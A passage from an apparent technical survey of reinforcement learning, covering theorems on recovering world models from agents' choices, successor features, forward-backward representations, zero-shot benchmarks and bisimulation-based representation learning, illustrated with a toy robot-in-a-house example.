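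- take the detour first, and then, in 50 further detours from room A, reach room B at most k times
- wait first, and then, in 50 further detours from room A, reach room B more than k times

The first action only shows which option the robot has chosen. The goal has a depth of 101, with one step for the first action and two for each attempt. Since the robot can always get back to room A, its chance of success depends only on how many of the 50 detours work.

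If k = 39, the first option succeeds with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.58, so an optimal robot waits. If k = 40, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44, so it takes the detour. The observer raises k from 0 until the robot's first action changes, which happens at 40, and gets an estimate of (40 − 0.5)/50 = 0.79. A robot with δ = 0.1 also has to switch at 40, because the wrong option is too much worse at both k = 39 and k = 40. With δ = 0.3, it could switch at 39, 40 or 41.

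The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent doesn't have to carry out any of the plans, since its first choice for each goal is enough. Richens and colleagues' procedure derives a model from a policy and its goals. They compare it with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model.

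### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075.

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same bound at n = 901, even though it may achieve these goals only a tenth as often as the best policy. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

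The bound is useless at n = 1, and a companion theorem shows that no better bound is possible there. If an agent's goals are all about the next step, its policy places no limits on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. For example, if an optimal robot walks when its goal is to be in room B at the next step, we can infer only that no other action is more likely to get it there. Walking would also be optimal if all actions had the same effect, and the probability of reaching room B could then be anything from 0 to 1.

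Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of training, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. At a goal depth of 50, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked on average.

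Increasing the goal depth beyond 100 barely reduced the error. With 10,000 steps of training, the error was 0.066 at a depth of 10, 0.032 at a depth of 100, and 0.031 at a depth of 600. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents. They had about 100 samples for each state and action, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from that many samples is typically off by about 0.03.

These agents were model-based, although the procedure had no access to their models. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent trained on many goals would have one.

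### What the policy encodes and what the agent uses

Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An agent could, for example, look up its first action for every goal in a huge table. For the detour goals, the table would list "wait" for k from 0 to 39 and "detour" for k from 40 to 50. An observer could recover the detour's chance of success from these entries, but the table contains no prediction of where a detour will lead. Such a table would be far too large to build for all goals of depth 101, so a practical agent needs something more compact, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. This argument is about efficiency, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

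The argument about neural networks has a similar gap. Richens and colleagues conclude that the activity of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because a network's activity determines its choices. But the activity produced by a single goal only has to determine one choice, while the observer needs the agent's choices for many goals to reconstruct the model. The information could be spread through the network's weights without the whole model ever being active at once.

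If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, the procedure may miss knowledge that a probe of the agent's internal activity would find. An observer who assumes that the agent plans well given its own model can use the same procedure to recover that model, even if it is wrong.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. An agent with δ = 0.5 could flip a coin for every either-or goal and still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but we could learn nothing about the environment from its choices.

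Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough. With 50 attempts, the goal in the detour example covers 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sequences of successes and failures. Each simpler goal offers only two sequences, either r successes in a row or s failures in a row. Suppose an optimal robot would rather aim for seven successful detours in a row than for one failure, but would rather aim for one failure than for eight successes. If p is the detour's chance of success, then p⁷ is at least 1 − p and p⁸ is at most 1 − p, so p must be between about 0.797 and 0.812. The error from such goals shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n.

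The theorem also holds if the agent can't see the full state, even if all states look the same to it, which Cifuentes admits seems odd. It holds because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first choice, the agent can move at random until the required attempts have taken place, so it only needs to know which option has better odds. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Moving at random is slow, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay could make the result false. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

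In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) considers an agent that bets on whether a particular observation will follow a given series of actions. To bet well on average, the agent must usually pick the more likely outcome when the odds aren't close to even. Its bets don't reveal the odds, because it would bet the same way on an event with a probability of 0.6 as on one with a probability of 0.9.

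To estimate the event's probability, the observer lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. If the event has a probability of 0.8, an optimal agent prefers the bet to eight of the ten lotteries, so the observer's estimate is 8/10, or 0.8.

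Nayebi also calculates how much an agent's success rate falls when it merges histories that it should keep apart. Suppose an observation has an 80 per cent chance of following one history and a 20 per cent chance of following another. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after each. Its average success rate is then at least 37.5 per cent below the best achievable rate. If only a tenth of its bets test this distinction, the minimum shortfall is 3.75 per cent, and if none do, merging the histories does not lower its success rate. Nayebi uses the same reasoning to derive conditions under which two agents must keep the same distinctions.

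Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments requires the agent to perform well only on average over the goals used to recover the model. The agent can still be quite wrong about some transitions, so the theorem bounds only the average error. Part of that bound is at least as large as the agent's average regret, and longer goals don't reduce it. Nayebi also cites two other papers from 2026 on recovering models in fully observed environments, one by Harwood and colleagues and one by Khetarpal and colleagues.

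### Agents that know only part of their environment

A guarantee that covers every goal becomes harder to meet as the goals get longer. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an agent that isn't optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. Suppose the agent achieves 99 per cent of the best possible success rate on some task. On a longer goal that requires completing the task 230 times, returning to the start each time, it achieves at most about 10 per cent of the best possible rate. The proof is limited to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal.

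This result is compatible with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it limits the accuracy that longer goals can guarantee. For example, if an agent's relative success falls by 1 per cent with each additional step in the sequence, the guarantee is strongest at a depth of about 100. For P = 0.5, the bound on the error never falls below about 0.12.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions one at a time. They ask the agent to choose between achieving exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts, for each r from 0 to N − 1, and check whether its choices are consistent with the true probability. For a certified transition, with δ below one half, the error is at most:

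1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks faster than the original bound as N grows, but the second doesn't shrink. The new bound is therefore tighter for small failure rates and moderately long goals, while the original becomes tighter once N is large enough if δ stays fixed. The table compares the four results for P = 0.5, 50 attempts, and a failure rate or average regret of 0.1.

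| Result | Type of policy | Where the agent must do well | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | deterministic | every goal up to the maximum depth | 0.075 |
| Cifuentes | stochastic | every goal up to the maximum depth | 0.12 |
| Nayebi | stochastic | on average over the test goals | 0.39 on average, plus a term that shrinks with more attempts |
| Lu and colleagues | deterministic | test goals for one certified transition | 0.044 |

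Lu and colleagues can certify a transition only if they know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. Their method can therefore check an agent's knowledge of an environment the observer already understands, but it is less useful for learning about an unfamiliar one.

A demonstration of the method used a simulated maze with 625 cells and an agent that planned with a learned model. A key and a door were placed at certified transitions, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a near-optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

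An agent's behaviour is less informative about its world model where the agent does badly. Lu and colleagues prove that one can construct a wrong model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees only the failures therefore can't tell whether the agent has a poor model or plans poorly with a good one.

### How the recovered model depends on the goals

The original theorem starts from a given list of states, and "every goal" means every goal that refers to those states. The example of the robot's house shows how much depends on which states are on the list. None of the four papers works through such an example, but the conclusions follow from their definitions.

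The theorem doesn't apply to the house with all 8 states, because no action repairs a broken vase. The counting procedure would not work for the vase either, since it needs many attempts and the vase can break only once.

Now suppose the goals mention only the room and the robot's actions. The two rooms form a controlled Markov process of their own, and the robot can get from either room to the other, so the theorem applies. If a robot does well at these goals, an observer can infer from its choices that walking always changes the room, that a detour changes it with probability 0.8, and that waiting never changes it.

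An observer may learn nothing about the vase or the lamp from the robot's choices. Suppose that in a second house, walking spares the vase and the lamp is always on. Every goal about rooms has the same highest probability of success in both houses, and a policy that depends only on the room can be optimal in both. So the observer can't tell from the robot's choices for these goals which house it is in. The robot has to be general only about rooms, and the observer recovers only the dynamics of the two rooms.

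If the goals involve both the room and the lamp, the observer can recover more, such as the 0.4 probability that a detour from room A leads to room B with the lamp on. A robot that had to plan only for rewards 1, 2 and 3 could be wrong about this probability, but the error would reduce its success at a goal that requires both at once.

As with rewards, a robot may need to know about something that its goals never mention. In the version of the house with shards on the floor, a broken vase lowers the detour's chance of success to 0.5. Given the earlier goal with 50 detours and a vase that starts intact, the robot should break the vase if it is aiming for few successes and protect it if it is aiming for many. An optimal robot would now switch at k = 33, and the observer would estimate the detour's chance of success as 0.65, which is wrong for both an intact and a broken vase. The theorem no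 longer applies if the state includes only the room, because the room and the action don't determine the probabilities of what happens next. The robot has to take the vase into account, but an observer who describes the house only by its rooms would see no sign that the vase caused the wrong estimate.

Richens and colleagues point out that even a complete set of transition probabilities generally doesn't show whether one of two variables that change together causes the other. An agent doesn't need to know this to achieve goals in a fixed environment, but it may if the environment changes. An agent could therefore be optimal for every goal in one environment and still do badly when part of that environment works differently.

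## Building and testing one representation for many rewards

An agent that must succeed at many goals needs some kind of general model, but the proofs of this don't show how to build one. A model-based agent can replan whenever the reward changes, but planning takes time. The agent can instead work out in advance where its policies lead in the long run, and store the result in a form it can later combine with any reward.

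### Successor features

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. For a fixed policy, it describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits discounted. Suppose the robot starts in room A with the vase intact and the lamp off, then walks to room B and waits there with the vase broken. With γ = 0.9, the starting state counts as 1 visit, and the time in room B adds 9 discounted visits, half of them with the lamp on. For any reward function, multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value.

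Large environments have too many states for such a list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the states with a smaller set of features. In the simplest case, φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = φ(s) · w

The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted sums of the features, starting with the current state:

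ψπ(s, a) = the expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum:

Qπ(s, a) = ψπ(s, a) · w

Here ψπ depends on the environment and the policy, and w depends only on the reward. When the reward changes, the agent only has to find new weights, which it can fit to a sample of rewards. Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so the agent can learn them with ordinary methods for learning values.

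The robot example uses three features. The first equals 1 when the robot is in room B, the second when the vase is broken, and the third when the lamp is on. The table compares two policies from the same starting state.

| | "Walk, then wait" | "Detour until in B, then wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features | (9, 9, 4.5) | (8.78, 0, 4.5) |
| Value under reward 1, weights (1, 0, 0) | 9 | 8.78 |
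| Value under reward 2, weights (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 8.78 |
| Value under reward 3, weights (0, 0, 1) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The detour scores slightly lower for room B because one attempt in five fails. The robot can now choose to walk under reward 1 and take the detour under reward 2 without further learning. It can also handle new penalties. If the penalty for a broken vase is c per step, walking is worth 9 − 9c and the detour is still worth 8.78.

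### Improving on the stored policies

Generalized policy improvement lets an agent combine the policies in a library. At every step, the agent looks up the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good in every state as every policy in the library. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy can fall short of the best stored policy in any state by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

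The resulting policy can be much better than any in the library. Suppose the robot now loses 1 for every step in room B. Both stored policies head for that room, and from room A they are worth −9 and −8.78. Waiting one step before starting the detour is worth −7.9, so the robot waits. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never enters room B and loses nothing. This policy is optimal for the new reward, even though the stored policies serve the opposite goal.

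Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss on a new task by its distance from the nearest task the agent has solved:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × distance between the weights + ε)

Here φmax is the length of the longest feature vector. If the robot has solved only reward 1 and is then given reward 2, the distance is 1 and the bound is about 35, which is more than any policy could lose. The actual loss is zero. A single detour followed by the old policy is worth 7.2 and walking is worth 0, so the robot finds the detour by itself.

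In one of the paper's experiments, an agent crossed four rooms and collected three kinds of objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies in another way, and that method earned about twice as much as Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others. However, the designers used the distances to all 12 targets as its features, which already identified the places that might matter.

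### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, remove the need to supply features or a library of policies. Their forward-backward (FB) representation consists of two functions, F and B, which neural networks learn from experience without rewards. Each outputs a vector of d numbers. A task vector z, also with d numbers, selects a policy:

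πz(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z) · z

F and B must also predict where that policy leads:

M(s, a, s′, a′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) × ρ(s′, a′)

M is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a′ in state s′ if it starts with action a in state s and then follows πz. The factor ρ measures how common the pair (s′, a′) is in the training data. Roughly, F describes the future of a state, and B describes the ways of reaching it.

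To turn a reward into a task vector, the agent averages over its data:

z = the average of R(s, a) B(s, a)

Multiplying M by the rewards and summing gives the value of the policy πz, which equals F(s, a, z) · z. Since πz always picks the action with the largest F · z, it picks the best action according to its own values. Those values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation for an optimal policy, so πz is optimal if F and B are exact. To reach a known target, the agent sets z to the target's B vector, and it can subtract from z the B vectors of places it should avoid.

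The robot's house has 24 state-action pairs. An exact representation could use d = 24, with F listing the discounted visits to each pair and z listing the 24 rewards. A smaller d gives an approximation. If the average error is at most ε from every starting pair, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the loss is at most 0.3.

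Each training step uses one recorded transition, one independently sampled state-action pair from the data and one random z. It adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits to the sampled pair equal γ times the visits to it predicted from the next state, plus 1 if the sampled pair is the transition's own state-action pair.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent reached its goals more often as d increased, and at the best setting the method did as well as methods built for reaching goals. With d = 25 in one maze, the agent often stopped next to its goal. For harder rewards, such as going to the nearer of two targets, Touati and Ollivier show examples of successful paths but no success rates.

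### Collecting data before the reward is known

FB training needs data that covers the environment, and Touati and Ollivier say their method doesn't solve the problem of collecting it. They collected data by having the agent act at random or follow the policies for random task vectors. Jin, Krishnamurthy, Simchowitz and Yu (2020) study reward-free exploration in finite environments. Their agent gathers a set of transitions such that, for any reward, a policy that is optimal on the set is nearly optimal in the real environment. Touati and Ollivier report that Jin and colleagues proved tight bounds on how large this set must be, but note that the agent still has to compute a policy for each reward.

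Reward-free exploration takes more steps because the robot must keep more states separate. Suppose it needs 100 samples of each action in each separate state. If it knows that it will face reward 1, it needs to distinguish only the two rooms, so about 600 steps are enough. If it knows nothing about the reward, it needs about 2,400. With 20 more lamps in the house, it would still need about 600 steps for reward 1, but about 2.5 billion without knowing the reward. Reward-free exploration can also do damage, since sampling "walk" 100 times in each of the four states with an intact vase would break 400 vases.

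### Zero-shot benchmarks

In a zero-shot test, the agent trains without rewards, then receives a reward function and must act on it without further training. In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on 65 tasks, using 13 datasets from two collections, ExoRL and OGBench. ExoRL's tasks reward movement, and its data covers the environment well. OGBench's tasks involve reaching goals, and its data covers less of the environment.

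Bagatella and colleagues' method, TD-JEPA, trains two encoders. A state encoder summarises the agent's situation for control, and a task encoder produces the features used to build rewards. For a robot in a building, they suggest, the state encoder might need joint angles and speeds while the task encoder needs only the layout. A predictor takes the encoded state, an action and a task vector, and predicts the discounted sum of future task features, known as the successor features. Fitting a new reward to the task features gives its task vector.

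The table shows average scores out of 1,000 for movement and average success rates, in percent, for goal reaching. HILP learns features from distances between states, and BYOL-γ learns to predict encoded states several steps ahead in the recorded behaviour.

| Tasks and input | FB | HILP | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, from state readings | 648 | 620 | 645 | 661 |
| Movement, from images | 456 | 391 | 582 | 629 |
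| Goal reaching, from state readings | 39.0 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 |
| Goal reaching, from images | 39.9 | 32.6 | 41.6 | 41.3 |

TD-JEPA clearly outperforms FB only on movement tasks with image inputs. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With state readings as input, FB succeeded 52 per cent of the time on one ant-maze dataset, against 20 per cent for TD-JEPA. HILP moved a single cube correctly 74 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for TD-JEPA.

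Scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) reimplemented all the methods, with shared settings where possible. On ExoRL's four walker tasks, their versions of TD-JEPA and FB scored 316 and 400, while Bagatella and colleagues report 785 and 812. The scores are therefore informative only when compared within the same paper.

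Zheng and colleagues examine whether FB training works as intended. In FB, the policy depends on F, and F has to predict where the policy leads, so each changes the other's target. They prove that the usual argument for convergence fails here, though FB might still converge for some other reason. In a test environment with three states and three actions, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

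Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts only where the policy that produced the recorded data leads, then improves on that policy once. On the three-state test, its errors fell to about one ten-millionth, though the comparison favors one-step FB because its target is easier. On the benchmarks, it scored higher than their FB in 8 of 10 domains. The largest gain was for a four-legged robot (645 against 246), and most of the other differences were small.

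One step of policy improvement is not always enough. Suppose the data comes from a robot that always waits, and the new reward is for being in room A with a broken vase. The robot should walk out and back. But one-step FB evaluates walking out as if the robot would then wait, as it did in the data. That would earn nothing, so one-step FB rates walking out no higher than waiting.

### Humanoid robots

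Researchers use the name "behavioural foundation model" for a system that has learned many behaviours in advance and performs one of them when it receives a goal, a reward or a movement to copy. FB is one example, but *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) also applies the name to models that learn by imitating an existing controller with parts of the instructions masked.

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained an FB model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 23 actuated parts. They explain that when d is limited and the data covers the environment poorly, FB tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on useful tasks. To prevent this, they added recordings of human movement. A second network is trained to distinguish the model's movements from the recorded ones,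 and the policy gets extra reward for movements that the network can't distinguish from human ones. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo performs comparably to methods trained for a single task and better than other unsupervised methods.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints to control. In simulation, the networks that estimate values receive 463 numbers describing the body, while the policy receives only a history of what the real robot can sense, 64 numbers at a time. *BFM-Zero* also varies masses, friction and sensor noise during training, and penalises movements that could damage the hardware.

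In simulation, the version robust enough for the real robot scored 222 on reward tasks, compared with 299 for a version with full information and no variation. Its error in copying movements was only about 2 per cent higher. Both versions trained on the same 40 long recordings. When Li and colleagues took target poses from a different collection of recordings, the error in reaching them was about a third higher, although copying whole movements from that collection was slightly more accurate.

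### Moving to a different environment

All these methods assume that the environment stays the same and only the reward changes. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) address transfer between environments in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, which describes research from 2018 to 2021. They describe each state by predictions of the "outcomes" that follow from it, where outcomes are features of the environment that matter for reward in many tasks. States in different environments can then have the same description, in which case a policy for one applies to the other.

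Vereecken and colleagues call the result optimal but limited transfer. They prove that it is optimal in environments where a fixed plan does as well as reacting to each state. It is limited because a policy carries over only where the descriptions in the two environments overlap. If a robot moves to a house with a staircase, and nothing in its old house had similar outcomes, its old policy gives it no action for the staircase. Their remedy is to transfer skills, such as unlocking a door, which apply wherever the right description occurs, regardless of the rest of the task.

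### What a small representation leaves out

The main objection to all of these methods is that a representation of limited size can't serve all rewards equally, so choosing one amounts to guessing which tasks will come up. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. With continuous states this number is infinite, and a larger network doesn't help. For any smaller d, some rewards have arbitrarily large errors in their predicted values. This is partly a matter of scale, since multiplying a reward by 1,000 multiplies its errors by 1,000, but it matters more that further training can't remove the errors.

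Such an error can be large with the robot's three features. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when it is in room B with the vase intact or in room A with the vase broken, and 0 otherwise. If all 8 states are equally common, this reward is uncorrelated with each feature. The best fit gives all three features zero weight, leaving only a constant, so all policies look equally good. But the detour policy has a value of 8.78, while "walk, then wait" has a value of 0. Adding a fourth feature for being in room B with a broken vase would solve the problem, but someone would have to know to add it.

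The choice remains even when the features are learned. Touati and Ollivier expect a small FB representation to keep slow, long-range patterns and blur local detail. One example is the table of the robot's future visits to each state if it always waits. With γ = 0.9, differences in the room or the vase have a weight of 10 because they last forever, while differences in the lamp have a weight of 1 because they last one step. The closest approximation with d = 4 therefore keeps the room and the vase and drops the lamp, which makes Reward 3 look like a constant 0.5.

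Other reward-free training goals also favor some features over others. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) trains an encoder to tell which action led from one state to the next, and whether one state really followed another. In a 6-by-6 grid world seen through images, an agent with this encoder did as well as one that received the exact position. In the robot's house, though, the lamp helps with neither prediction, so the encoder could drop it without doing worse at either. The robot then couldn't tell whether to wait or walk if it earned reward for waiting while the lamp was on and walking while it was off.

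FB training also depends on the data. It averages its errors over the recorded pairs, so a small representation is least accurate where the agent has rarely been. In Meta Motivo, the data is a more deliberate choice, since the human recordings favour physical tasks that people already perform.

### Replies to the objection

Touati and Ollivier accept that some information about the reward is lost, but reply that d can be large because the computation required grows only in proportion to d. They argue that d = 2n is enough for navigating an n-dimensional grid, and about 100 was enough in Ms. Pac-Man, which has a huge number of possible screens. They also consider it reasonable to favor long-range patterns when nothing is known about the reward. But in Ms. Pac-Man they trained B only on the character's position, so the experiment shows that d = 100 can be enough for rewards that depend on position,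 but doesn't test rewards that depend on other things, such as the number of dots left.

They recommend this kind of restriction when designers know which parts of the state will matter. B then takes only those parts as input, while F still takes the whole state. With a large enough d, the agent can handle any reward that depends only on those parts, including the one that combined the room and the vase. This makes the assumption about tasks explicit, which is better than leaving it to the training data.

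*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that guarantees for successor features are possible even when the reward isn't a weighted sum of the features. These guarantees don't help in a case like the room-and-vase reward, where a good policy and a useless one have the same fitted value.

The agent can also keep learning once it knows the reward. On image tasks, Bagatella and colleagues found that agents starting from a pretrained policy learned much faster than those starting from scratch, often even with the state encoder frozen. Li and colleagues keep the networks fixed and search for a better task vector by trial and error in the simulator. I find continued learning the most convincing reply in practice, but it means giving up the claim that one representation is enough for every reward, and a frozen encoder still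 can't recover a distinction it has dropped.

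## Training experiments on what networks keep and discard

Researchers test which distinctions a network discards by varying the training signal and then measuring either how well the agent performs when irrelevant detail is present or what information its latent state contains.

### Control tasks with distracting backgrounds

In the usual test, a simulated robot learns to walk or hop from camera images in which a natural video replaces the plain background. The video affects neither the robot nor its reward, like the lamp in the robot's house under reward 1. The test includes nothing like the vase, which is also irrelevant under reward 1 but changes when the robot acts.

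Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, set out how the main methods differ. Their baseline is soft actor-critic (SAC), in which an actor network chooses actions, a critic network estimates their values, and the two share an encoder. DeepMDP, a method from 2019, trains the same encoder on two further losses:

reward-prediction loss = (predicted reward − actual reward)²

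self-prediction loss = −log(probability that the model gives to the next latent state)

DeepMDP turns the two conditions for a bisimulation into training targets. Its latent state has to predict the reward and the next latent state, but not the image, so the encoder can ignore the background video. Luo and colleagues ran DeepMDP without an image reconstruction loss. Such a loss would have encouraged the encoder to keep the background.

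Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), published in 2021, keeps both losses and adds a third, based on a policy-dependent bisimulation metric. For each pair of recorded observations:

metric loss = (distance between latent states − target distance)²

target distance = difference in reward + γ × transport distance between the predicted next latent states

The model predicts each next latent state as a Gaussian, so a simple formula gives a version of the transport distance between two predictions. If two frames show the same pose against different backgrounds, and the policy acts similarly in both, the target is close to zero and training moves the two latent vectors closer together.

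### Faults in the metric and attempts to repair them

The target distance includes the network's own estimates of other distances, so an error in one estimate can cause errors in others. When every observed reward is zero, all latent vectors can collapse to the same point, as the theory predicts. Distances that are too large can also raise the targets for other pairs, so that the vectors keep growing. An exact calculation shrinks such errors with each pass, but a network fitted to a sample of pairs is not guaranteed to do so. True distances have an upper limit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, no two states can be more than 10 apart. A variant called DBC-normed rescales its latent vectors to keep distances within a limit of this kind.

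*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* counters the collapse by using predicted rewards, drawn at random from a Gaussian whose standard deviation σ can't fall below a set minimum. Two draws from the same Gaussian differ by about 1.13σ on average. On most of the three robot-arm tasks tested, encoders trained with predicted rewards led to better policies than encoders trained with real ones. But the predictor learns sums of rewards over several steps, so part of the benefit may come from looking further ahead rather than from the randomness.

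The full method also gives the agent a bonus for moving away from the average of its experience, as measured by the metric. Its best success rates were 98.4 per cent on one hard robot-arm task and 87.9 per cent on another, higher than those of every method it was compared with, though with only three training runs per task. In one maze without rewards, the agent covered 87 per cent of the map in 100,000 steps, against 71 per cent for the next best method. That result tests only exploration, because the maze agents received their coordinates directly and trained no encoder.

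Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the policy-dependent metric compares average rewards. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability in each of two states, and in each state one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. If the rewarded action differs between the states, they require different behaviour. But the average reward is ½ in both, so if their futures also match, the metric assigns them a distance of zero. The revised metric averages the absolute difference between rewards drawn independently from each state, which is ½ here. But the reward part of each state's distance from itself is also ½, so the state distance alone still doesn't distinguish them. The training loss avoids this problem because it compares individual state-action pairs before any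 averaging.

Zhang and colleagues' second change lets training adjust c, the weight that balances the two parts of the target, which earlier methods fix in advance. The revised target is (1 − c) × difference in reward + c × distance between next states. They added both changes to two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, and report better policies on nine control tasks and three robot-arm tasks. They judged the changes by the reward the agents earned, which can rise for reasons unrelated to how much irrelevant detail the encoder drops.

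### Whether the metric earns the gains

Luo and colleagues measured that directly. They compared five metric-learning methods with SAC and DeepMDP on 370 combinations of task and distraction, and scored each encoder with a denoising factor:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average latent distance between two observations with the same robot state but different distractions. N is the average latent distance between two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. If P = 1 and N = 3, the factor is 0.5. The factor is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 for one whose output changes as much with a new background as with a new situation.

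DBC, the usual point of comparison in this field, did worst. SimSR did best on most tasks where the input was a list of sensor readings with random noise added, and RAP did best on most image tasks. Greyscale video backgrounds, the standard distraction in earlier papers, were not much harder than a plain background, even for SAC. Good scores on that test are therefore weak evidence that an encoder filters out distractions. Random noise in the background pixels was the hardest distraction for images.

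The table shows the paper's scores, out of 1,000, averaged over six of the sensor-reading tasks. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each latent vector to a standard mean and spread.

| Method | Metric loss | Self-prediction loss | Score without layer normalisation | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | yes | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | yes | 226 | 312 |
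| DBC-normed | yes | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | no | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP has no metric loss, but it performed as well as SimSR when layer normalisation was the only change made to it. SimSR already scales its vectors to a fixed length, and much of its success came from self-prediction.

Each encoder in these comparisons also learns from the critic, which makes the effect of the metric loss hard to isolate. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder on the metric loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only on self-prediction. Combining the two losses generally did no better than self-prediction alone. So most of the gains that earlier papers credited to the metric probably came from self-prediction and normalisation. The study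 covers simulated movement with one base algorithm, so the ranking could differ elsewhere.

The failure is consistent with the theory. The original bisimulation metric gives distance zero to observations that differ only in the distraction, but it is too hard to compute for images. The practical methods use policy-dependent versions, and a policy that reacts to the distraction can make it count as relevant. These methods also use rewards from experience collected by earlier policies and rely on an imperfect model of what comes next.

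### The same reward with different learning algorithms

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares agents that differ only in their learning algorithm, with the same environment, reward and main network. The agents saw a maze from above and had to make six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. One agent used DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns values only to help with that. Both learned to solve the maze.

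Halvagal and colleagues then measured how similar the latent vectors were for pairs of states that an MDP homomorphism merges and for pairs that share a best action. DQN gave similar vectors to the merged pairs but not to the pairs that share a best action, and PPO did the opposite. Only 5 per cent of the pairs that share a best action are also merged by the homomorphism, so overlap between the two groupings can't explain PPO's pattern.

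DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns only from its current policy's behaviour. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues used SARSA to train a third agent on a smaller maze. SARSA learns values, like DQN, but from current behaviour, like PPO. The SARSA agent's latent vectors followed DQN's pattern.

The results fit the criteria for exact merging, since DQN has to learn action values while PPO mainly has to learn which action is best. States that a homomorphism merges always have the same value, so DQN may have learned the distance to the goal rather than the symmetry. Low similarity also doesn't mean that a network has deleted a distinction. PPO's network still estimated values, though less accurately than DQN's.

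### Reading a latent state with a probe

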